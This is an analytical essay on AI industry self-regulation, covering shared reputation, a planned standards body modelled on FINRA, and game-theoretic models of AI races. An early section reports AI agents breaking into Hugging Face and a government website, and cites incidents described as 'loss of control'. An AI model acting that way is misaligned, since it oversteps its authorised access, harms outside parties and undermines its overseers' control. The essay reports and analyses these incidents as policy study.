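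Barnett and King tested the idea on the American chemical industry. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a voluntary programme on safety and the environment. Barnett and King measured how other companies' share prices moved in the five days after each of 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies with operations in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. These effects are small, and Barnett and King don't claim that they led companies to set up the programme.

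A shared reputation gives firms a reason to make rules together. Baniak and Grajzl point out in their model of such an industry that a firm's precautions also protect its rivals. Suppose an accident would cost one developer $100 million and cost each of its five rivals $20 million in lost trust. A $150 million precaution that is certain to prevent the accident isn't worth it to the developer alone, because it would save that developer only $100 million. But it would save the six together $200 million, so they would do well to agree that everyone must take it.

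Such an agreement may need every developer to take part. According to *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning roughly that it is only as good as the worst member's conduct. If that is true of AI, OpenAI and Anthropic can't protect their reputation while another developer is careless.

But one firm's trouble can also help its rivals. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes research on American brewing in which a state's prohibition law led to more breweries in neighbouring states. The number of breweries in a state fell only when many of its neighbours had banned alcohol. Similarly, a bank that stopped trusting OpenAI's agents might buy Anthropic's, or it might stop buying agents altogether. Only the second reaction would give Anthropic a reason to care about OpenAI's safety.

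### What happened after the summer of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, reports of similar misbehaviour followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro also reported that "misconfigurations" traced to one testing company, Irregular, had led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. These three developers therefore had a supplier in common, as well as any shared reputation.

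Much of the political pressure that followed fell on the industry as a whole. The White House Accord's promise about hacking applies to all six signatories, including Google and Nvidia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* cites rogue agents as one reason for the growing concern among political and industry leaders behind the Paris call. In December, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was preparing to present ideas at a G20 meeting, where his government wanted to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that executives from six companies also came to Buckingham Palace to launch principles on responsibility for AI, which the companies had helped write. The principles aren't meant to shape regulation.

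The clearest legal penalty, however, was for one company, OpenAI, which California sued in November. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

This is roughly what a reputation commons would produce, but it is weak evidence for one. Several developers had incidents of their own, so politicians who regulated them all may have been responding to what each had done. They may also have worried about what the models could do, regardless of who made them. A better test would be to check whether a developer with no incidents lost customers or investors after a rival's accident, much as Barnett and King did for the chemical industry.

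The commons could also shrink if outsiders can compare developers' safety, as Gray Swan's tracker is meant to let them do, because they would have less reason to blame one developer for another's failure. Each company would have more reason to be careful itself but less reason to pay for policing the others.

### The principles applied to AI developers

AI developers lack much of what the lasting groups Ostrom studied had, even if they share a reputation worth protecting. The marks below are a judgement of conditions in early December 2026, and some are debatable.

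| Principle | Among AI developers | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Absent | A company can release a model in the United States without joining any of the joint arrangements. |
| 2. Fit | Partly met | Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets risk thresholds for its own models. |
| 3. Collective choice | Partly met | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning the standards body, but Cohere isn't among the planners. |
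| 4. Monitoring | Partly met | OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal systems. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Absent | None of the joint pledges states a penalty. |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Absent | The White House Accord names nobody to settle disputes about what it requires. |
| 7. Right to organise | Met | President Trump signed the Accord, in which six companies agreed to meet to set standards. |
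| 8. Nested layers | Partly met | Each Accord company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, with no common body above them. |

The principles differ so much in their support that counting the marks would be misleading. Monitoring deserves the most attention, since monitors who answer to the users had the best record in the 2010 review. In Alanya, the fisher who catches a cheat is the one whose fish the cheat was trying to take. OpenAI itself made the agreements with its four evaluators, so they don't answer to Google or Anthropic, which would lose if OpenAI cut corners. The planned standards body could improve on this by having members pay evaluators jointly. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the three companies had first wanted federal oversight, which could have provided another kind of independent monitor.

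The missing boundary is harder to fix. A new developer can enter the market and damage everyone's reputation without having agreed to anything, much as a newly licensed boat could fish at Bodrum.

The mark for the right to organise may also be too high. Barnett and King note that antitrust law often prevents central industry bodies from controlling and punishing their members. Developers could then be free to write rules together but not to enforce them. They would struggle to meet the two missing principles, on penalties and disputes, without the government's help.

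### Members and bystanders

The fishers of Alanya made the rules and were the main people who would suffer if the rules failed. But most people an AI accident could hurt are not AI developers. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI should contain its agents, and a hospital whose network a model broke into would have had no say either. If Ostrom's third principle covers everybody affected by the rules, rather than just the companies that follow them, AI developers almost entirely fail to meet it.

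This changes which precautions the group will choose. In the earlier example, an accident cost the six developers a combined $200 million. Suppose it also does $1 billion of damage to outsiders, who receive no compensation. A precaution that costs $500 million is worthwhile for society, but the developers would rationally reject it, even if they cooperated perfectly. Making them pay for the damage would bring their interests closer to the public's, at least for accidents small enough that they could afford to pay.

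A group can also protect its reputation without making anyone safer. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, chemical companies hoped that Responsible Care would improve the industry's reputation by addressing environmental and safety concerns. The companies opened their plants to visitors and advertised heavily, and accidents at member companies did less harm to other firms' share prices. But earlier studies that Barnett and King cite found that members did not reduce their pollution any faster than non-members. The programme seems to have helped investors, but it is much less clear that it helped people living near the plants.

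## Members, money and votes in a self-regulating body

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could, like Responsible Care, improve its members' reputation without making anyone safer. Much depends on who joins it, who pays for it and who votes.

### From a federal body to a private one

The idea became prominent on July 14, 2026, when Hassabis published his proposal. A developer from any country would become a "Frontier Lab" by building a model that scored above the body's thresholds. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of access to the American market. The industry would provide most of the money, which would have to be enough to hire top researchers and pay for large-scale testing. The body would consult developers about its first tests and later write secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If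 the situation were serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei agreed with the plan's direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering its own independent regulator.

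Stan reports that a draft executive order on federal oversight then failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies were already talking before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, and by late September they planned to go ahead alone. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to later reports that Stan cites, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

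The companies had not decided whether the Authority would also test models itself, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, Prothom Alo's Bengali summary of The Information's reporting. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as possible chief executives. People involved in the plan doubted that the government's testing centre had the money or technical capacity to test the most advanced models.

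As of early December 2026, the Authority still appears to be only a plan. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on a standards body with the other two companies, but the name, the timetable and the candidates come from unnamed sources. A report that the body formally launched in October is unreliable. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, describes the 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". It quotes his new view that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Amodei, who runs one of the three companies planning the Authority, therefore presumably regards it as a stopgap at best.

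The delay also creates a problem with the White House Accord, whose signatories are due to hire external auditors by the end of December. If the Authority starts certifying auditors in the spring, each company will already have one. The Authority would then have to approve the existing choices or tell a founder to change auditors, which would be awkward for a new organisation that depends on its founders.

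### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for both plans, oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Federal law requires nearly every broker-dealer that does business with the public to join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. Its more than 3,000 member firms fund it, without taxpayer money, through fees based on factors such as revenue, staff and trading.

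FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect only seven governors, and they vote by size. Firms with 500 or more registered staff elect three, firms with 150 or fewer elect three, and those in between elect one. Small firms had more influence before 2007, when FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Until then, every member could vote on every elected seat, and most members were small. Members voted to give this up, with about 64% in favour, in return for a single payment of $35,000 per firm. Some small firms went to court over it.

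FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry. A firm that objects can appeal inside FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, and finally to a federal court. FINRA has to file its rule changes with the SEC, which can reject them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, inspect its work and remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business.

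| | FINRA | Hassabis' proposal | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public, by law | Developers above a benchmark threshold, voluntarily at first | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; terms for others unclear |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Unclear |
| Who governs | A board with more public than industry governors | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unclear |
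| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which ends the firm's business with the public | Eventually, exclusion from the American market | Unclear |
| Who supervises it | The SEC | The federal government | Nobody in government |

The Authority could copy FINRA's board and fees, but it couldn't make membership mandatory, as the law does for brokers. If it expelled Anthropic, Anthropic could still release its next model immediately and would no longer pay the membership fee.

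The NASD is a closer precedent, because for most of its history brokers could legally stay out. The Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed such associations, also let them bar members from giving non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. A dealer who stayed out had to buy at the same price as the public and so had trouble making money by reselling. Most joined, although Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983.

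This shows that a self-regulatory organisation can recruit a whole industry without compulsion. But this organisation could offer members something they badly wanted, a statute let it withhold that benefit from non-members, and a federal agency supervised it from the start. The Authority would begin without such a statute or a supervising agency.

### What membership could be worth

The NASD's discounts are an example of what economists call a club good, a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. James Buchanan set out the theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), which asks how many people should share such a benefit. Suppose a swimming pool costs $40,000 a year to run, and crowding costs each member $100 for every person in the club. With *n* members, each bears a cost of 40,000/*n* + 100*n* dollars:

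| Members | Share of running costs | Crowding | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 40 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |

Twenty is the best size. Beyond that, a new member costs the others more in crowding than it saves them in fees.

A standards body can also get crowded, in a sense, because each new member slows agreement and a careless one can ruin its reputation. But unlike people who swim elsewhere, a developer outside the Authority could harm everybody by releasing a dangerous model. The size that suits the members could therefore be much too small for the public.

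Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). Members take on costs that the law doesn't require, and in return they get to use the programme's good name. The public gets cleaner air as a by-product. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities, some of which had joined ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental effects. They found that joining improved compliance with government regulations, and they suspect that the standard's good reputation persuaded facilities to do things they wouldn't have done alone. But careful firms are more likely to join, and statistical corrections for this are never perfect.

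So the Authority needs a valuable benefit that it can withhold. Hassabis hopes prestige will be that benefit. TechCentral reports that he told Axios that being tested signals that a lab matters, and called this a "prestige kind of asset". Prestige seems too weak an incentive, because in his proposal a developer becomes a Frontier Lab by building a model that scores well, so the prestige comes from the model's capability. A company that refused the review could still publish its scores and get most of the prestige. A label reserved for reviewed models would work better, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already famous and don't need it much.

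The label would be worth more if hospitals and banks bought only models that had passed, because a developer that left would then lose sales at once. The Authority could also offer members warnings about new jailbreaks. But withholding them from outsiders would leave those developers' users exposed, so a body whose purpose is safety should be reluctant to use warnings to attract members. The three founders also already share such information through the Frontier Model Forum.

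The most valuable benefit of membership would probably be protection from sudden government action. TechCentral links the industry's quick agreement on Hassabis' plan to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 about a month earlier, which showed that the US government could shut down the strongest models without warning. Developers would accept a great deal of testing in exchange for an assurance that a model that passed would stay on the market. Only the government can give that assurance, so the companies have lost this benefit by going ahead alone.

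### Strict rules or many members

The stricter a club's rules are, the fewer companies will find the benefit worth the cost. Suppose membership is worth $100 million to each of five developers, and a week's delay for testing costs them $20 million, $24 million, $30 million, $60 million and $120 million respectively. Each joins if the delay costs it less than membership is worth:

| Weeks of testing required | Developers that join | Total weeks of testing |
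|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The three-week rule produces the most testing but may not make the public safest, because the developer that loses most from delay never joins, and that developer may have the strongest model. The table also treats the value of membership as fixed. If customers notice that the strict club's models cause fewer accidents, its label will be worth more and the club can attract members that would have stayed out. But customers may never hear of a label that only two companies carry.

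Companies that make DNA to order have faced this trade-off since 2009, when five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members check the genetic sequence in each order against a database of dangerous pathogens, and they check who the customer is. The consortium has long said that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

They nearly ended up with a weaker standard. Earlier in 2009, two companies, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed comparing orders automatically with a list of dangerous sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper than having human experts review suspicious matches, as a rival code from a mostly European trade group proposed. Critics objected that the automatic method would miss too much. Both companies then helped found the consortium, which also uses expert review.

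Screening DNA orders costs money and delays some of them, and a customer who dislikes this can buy from a company that doesn't screen. Most of these customers probably just want cheaper DNA, but somebody who wanted to make a pathogen would have the strongest reason to avoid screening. A consortium with 80% of the capacity may therefore prevent far less than 80% of the danger. Similarly, a criminal looking for help with a cyberattack will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so it doesn't matter much how many other developers have good ones.

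One solution is for buyers to reward screening. In 2024 the White House science office announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. The policy did not require suppliers to screen, but it gave them more reason to. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, so the DNA industry offers little evidence on how well this approach works. A similar rule for AI models that federal agencies buy would be one of the simplest ways to give the Authority's label some value, and it wouldn't need a new regulator.

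Strict rules also cost small developers more relative to their size. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this objection to Amodei's proposals for legislation. Ya Libnan quotes him calling the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". The Authority could partly address this objection by exempting weaker models, as Hassabis proposes.

### Who should pay and who should vote

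FINRA would lose little if one of its 3,000 members stopped paying, but the Authority would be much more fragile. Suppose it costs $300 million a year and its three founders each pay a third. If Google left, the other two would each have to pay $150 million instead of $100 million, or the Authority would have to lay off staff. Even a hint that Google might leave could be enough to soften a rule it disliked.

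Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, list funding as the first of five questions about any self-regulating body. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The public majority on FINRA's board is meant to prevent this kind of influence, but they note a continuing concern that public governors develop conflicts of interest too.

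Their other questions are about problems that FINRA mostly doesn't have:

- **Security.** FINRA's examinations have never produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would soon produce some, and foreign spies would have every reason to break in. If intelligence agencies take over to protect it, the public loses an independent reviewer. If they stay away, a foreign government might discover a dangerous capability first.
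- **Legitimacy.** Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo won't readily accept an American body with industry funding as a judge of international standards. The public may not trust a reviewer that looks for bioweapons but ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access.** A company can currently decide afresh at each release what evaluators get to see. People who can test these models well are also scarce, and most of them work for the developers.
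- **Measurement.** Because models keep changing, they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model.

The worry about legitimacy is well founded, because many governments want to replace the kind of self-regulation the Authority would practise. In September, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

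Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's main proposal is to divide the work among three separately funded groups. The first would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and would take no industry money. The second would provide shared testing tools with money from developers, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks. The third, made up of institutions with a record of serving the public, would do the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute its experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights. Developers would also commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. That access would include models they use only internally.

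The division would make it harder for a developer to weaken the definition of "safe" by threatening to stop paying. Its writers would still need to learn from developers, who know most about how models fail, but they could do that without taking developers' money. It is less clear who would provide the neutral money. Congress is at an impasse over AI, and a foundation would probably bring its own views about risk. The multi-year commitment looks easier, since the three founders could sign one without anyone else's help, and it would solve the problem of Google's hint.

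Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about political control. He opposes a regulator that the White House controls and argues for independent standard-setting and auditing that builds on companies' existing safety systems. A private body might well be more stable than an agency whose leaders change with each president, but it would still need protection from its founders.

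Votes are the usual protection, but both simple ways of allocating them have problems. If votes are proportional to fees and the founders pay three quarters of the budget, they can pass any rule over everyone else's objections. If each member has one vote, six smaller developers can outvote the three companies that know most about the strongest models, and could write rules that burden only those three. FINRA avoids both outcomes by reserving board seats for firms of each size and giving the public more seats than the industry.

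FINRA's board, however, chooses its own public governors, which is tolerable because the SEC can step in. At the Authority, the founders would presumably choose the first public governors, who might then help choose their successors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. This would help most if those governments and organisations picked their own representatives and the founders had no veto.

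### Developers outside the founding group

Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord, but they aren't among the Authority's three planners. They could be useful members, since each has already promised an external audit that the Authority could standardise. But if they joined later, they would have to accept rules that competitors had written, so it would make sense for the founders to invite them before settling the voting rules.

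Open-weight developers, which have included Meta, are harder to accommodate. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. A developer can withdraw a closed model if somebody discovers a new danger, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, so a careful test would have to measure what the model can do after an attacker has altered it. The Authority's approval would mean very little if it tested only the original version, but requiring safeguards that survive alteration might in effect forbid the publication of the strongest models.

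Hassabis would apply the same review to open and closed models, but his benchmark threshold could leave a gap. Suppose a model needs a score of 60 to count as Frontier-class in 2027, and the body raises this to 80 in 2028 to keep up with progress. An open-weight model that scores 70 in 2028 would escape review, even though a closed model with that score would have needed review in 2027. Attackers could find the open model just as useful as the earlier closed one, unless defences had improved. A second threshold that stayed fixed until defences improved would close the gap, though it would bring more small developers into the system each year.

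Chinese developers have the least reason to join. TechCentral notes that DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are nearing frontier-class capabilities and that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make them submit models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, so he may not accept the purpose of a review. Hassabis' eventual penalty, exclusion from the American market, would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away. American cloud companies would have to stop hosting the model, but an attacker could still run it anywhere.

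Submitting a model would also give an American organisation early access to a Chinese company's most valuable product. Under Hassabis' plan, that organisation would work with the US National Labs on national security tests, which would make the arrangement even less attractive in Beijing. On this point, at least, a body without government oversight has a small advantage.

Amodei's proposal leaves Chinese companies out of the group. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that he wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards first, with limited exemptions from antitrust law, while governments pursue a separate agreement with China. The Authority and a Chinese counterpart could then run the same tests on their own members' models and exchange the results. Each would have to trust results it couldn't check, and Amodei warns that any agreement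 with an authoritarian government has to address the risk of secret non-compliance.

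## Defection and promises that depend on rivals

A standards body with fair votes and secure funding can still fail if a member gains more by openly breaking its rules or leaving than by complying. Whether a member gains from defecting in these ways depends partly on what the other members do, so economists and political scientists study defection with simple models called games, in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices.

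### Two similar games

Suppose developers A and B have agreed to test every new model for an extra month. Each can comply, or defect by releasing early. The payoffs below are invented and combine profit, reputation and the developer's share of any harm. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| What happens | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| A defects, B complies | 5 | 2 |
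| Both comply | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| A complies, B defects | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by defecting whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true of B, so both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had complied.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game, A does best by doing whatever B does. If A thinks B will comply with probability *p*, complying is worth 3*p* to A and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so complying is better when *p* is above 50%. Two companies that are both willing to wait could still release early if each puts the other's chance of waiting at 40%.

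The games differ only in what a developer gets by releasing early while its rival waits. That difference determines whether proof that the rival is waiting is enough to persuade the developer to wait too.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models choose in game-theory scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This is the benchmark's assumption, not a finding about companies, but it seems reasonable. If it is right, developers should find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on how fast to build the next one.

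### Evidence about which game it is

If a developer knew for certain that its rivals were waiting, it would wait too in a stag hunt but hurry in a prisoner's dilemma. Its choice would therefore be the most informative evidence of which game developers are in. Nobody has been able to observe this, because developers can't reliably see one another's testing.

A company that ships a month early gains a lot by defecting alone if it keeps the new customers for years, but little if they leave as soon as the rival's model comes out. Sales records would help establish which happens. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever is first but acknowledge that it may not exist. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market and the regulations, and some studies find that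 these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

Willingness to accept inspection is also evidence that a company will keep its promises, since one that planned to cheat would want to keep evaluators out. Restraint that no rival has matched is evidence too. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public without any promise from OpenAI or Google to do likewise, which suggests that waiting alone isn't always ruinous. But Mythos was an unusually dangerous model, and releasing it could have badly harmed Anthropic too. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if a test result were borderline and a large customer were waiting.

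The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. It also finds limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Developers' incentives to defect probably depend on the model being released. When a release would clearly end in disaster, developers may be in a stag hunt or have no wish to defect. In the more common case where the danger is uncertain, the prisoner's dilemma seems a safer assumption.

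### When future dealings deter defection

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, A may comply if it expects to deal with B again. Suppose they play the same game every quarter, and each stops complying for good once it discovers that the other has defected. Let *d* be the weight A gives to next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next quarter is worth 9 now.

If B discovers a breach after *k* quarters, A gets 5 in each of those quarters and 1 in every later one. The two options are worth:

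- **Complying:** 3/(1 − *d*)
- **Defecting:** (5 − 4*d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*)

Complying pays when *d*^*k* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), which is 0.5. The longer a breach stays hidden, the more A has to care about the future:

| Quarters until discovery | Lowest *d* at which complying pays | Does A comply if *d* is 0.95? | Does A comply if *d* is 0.76? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
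| 4 | 0.84 | Yes | No |

The last column represents a patient company that thinks the contest might end soon. Suppose *d* would be 0.95, but each quarter there is a 20% chance that the contest ends for good, perhaps because one developer gets too far ahead to catch. The contest then has an 80% chance of reaching the next quarter, so the effective weight is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Complying is still the better choice if B would discover a breach within two quarters, but not if it would take four.

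This still overstates the incentive to comply, because it leaves out anything gained after the contest ends. If the winner gets a large prize and cheating makes A more likely to win, A has another reason to cheat.

In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered it speculative to claim that the AI race would have a definite end. They thought AI development might be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and never reach a final goal. Such a race would still reward speed, but a company that broke an agreement would have to keep dealing with its rivals afterward. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Developers who believe this have more reason to expect a final winner than they did in 2019.

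### Five ways to improve the odds

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the game, and trust corresponds to *p*:

| Factor | What it means | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Developers expect one another to cooperate | *p* rises |
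| Shared Upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | The 3 rises |
| Low Exposure | A developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't | The 0 rises |
| Low Advantage | A developer gains little by exploiting others' cooperation | The 5 falls |
| Shared Downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | The 1 falls |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, raising the payoff for mutual compliance from 3 to 4 lowers the required *d*^*k* from 0.5 to 0.25. A company would then comply at a *d* of 0.76 even if a breach took four quarters to discover. Lowering the payoff for breaching while the rival complies from 5 to 4 reduces the requirement slightly less, to 0.33.

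Low Exposure makes it easier for developers to start complying, though it doesn't affect that calculation. In the stag hunt, if a lone complier gets 0.5 instead of 0, A needs to be only 33% confident that B will comply, rather than 50%. A standards body could limit the loss in a similar way by letting members commit to a new rule one month at a time, so that none risks losing more than a month by complying alone.

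The paper suggests correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the development process to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to high standards. OpenAI's summary of the paper cites Risk Salon as an example of Shared Upside. Risk Salon runs events where fraud and compliance staff from different companies exchange ideas. This presumably works partly because they have little to lose by taking part, but agreeing to delay a valuable model is much harder.

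### Racing to the precipice

Game theorists have also modeled AI races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

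A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but its win is more likely to end in disaster. How much risk it accepts depends on its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster if the maximum capability is 2, which means that the best possible team outscores the worst by twice as much as anybody could gain by dropping all precautions:

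| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them, as expected, but also, surprisingly, when teams know how far along their rivals are. A leader that knows its closest rival is far behind can be careful, but one that knows the rival is just behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. A team that doesn't know its rivals' progress has to choose one level of safety for both cases.

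Each team in the model chooses only once, so it cannot retaliate against a careless rival or keep a promise to a careful one. The information teams see is also about capability rather than compliance. Both limits weaken the model's case against letting developers see one another's test results. A standards body could tell its members that Google had completed the agreed tests without telling them how well its AI model had scored. That would support an agreement without showing rivals how close the race was.

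### Four possible worlds

Armstrong and colleagues assume that when enmity is highest, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The preprint, from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, is the source of the "Trust" case, in which two rivals would both rather wait. It models two states that must each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built.

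Depending on how bad that loss would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead one state is, and how uncertain the technology is, the states end up in one of four worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, because the danger outweighs anything they could win.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears being overtaken more than it fears disaster. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
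- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race, as in a stag hunt.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The preprint's formulas give the boundaries for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with uncertainty at the lower of the two levels in its graphs. The states are in Preemption if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times that benefit, and in Safe Harmony if it is greater. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause becomes easier to sustain.

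Now suppose that the harm from losing control is 2, but one state is so far ahead that it would win 90% of the time if both did the same thing. The states move from Trust to Subversion. The leader will pause even if the other races, but the state behind has little chance in a careful contest and so keeps racing. Assurances would no longer solve the problem, because the leader is already willing to pause and the other state doesn't want to.

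Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now see loss of control as more harmful than they used to, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This makes it more plausible that governments will reach the threshold for a pause, but a government can set up an institute without being willing to give up a race. The model also has only two players, who choose once, and treats each state as a single rational actor.

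Companies also differ from states in how much they can lose. A company can lose no more than everything it has, even if its model does far more damage than that to other people. In any disaster that doesn't destroy everyone, a company will therefore usually lose less than a government, which keeps its situation closer to Preemption.

### Pacing between companies

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that react to each other over time. At every moment, each chooses how fast to develop, from pausing to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the better of the two companies' AI models gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both companies' profits for good. The companies in the model care only about profits, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier than the model predicts.

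Two boundaries again determine the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, where safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the results depend on the effective risk of racing, a summary of how dangerous it is to race from the point where capabilities and safety are level:

| Effective risk | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms can't sustain permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
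| Above 1.0 | Pacing is stable, and racing forever isn't |

At a risk of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other and with safety would each do about 16% better by pacing together than by racing. But in the same example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. Neither firm can reach the better outcome alone, even though both can see it.

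Faster safety research helps because it raises the speed at which firms can safely develop, which leaves less to gain by racing. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant risk of 0.45 whenever capabilities were ahead of safety, firms that could not sustain pacing at the slower rate of safety progress would be unable to sustain a permanent race at the faster one.

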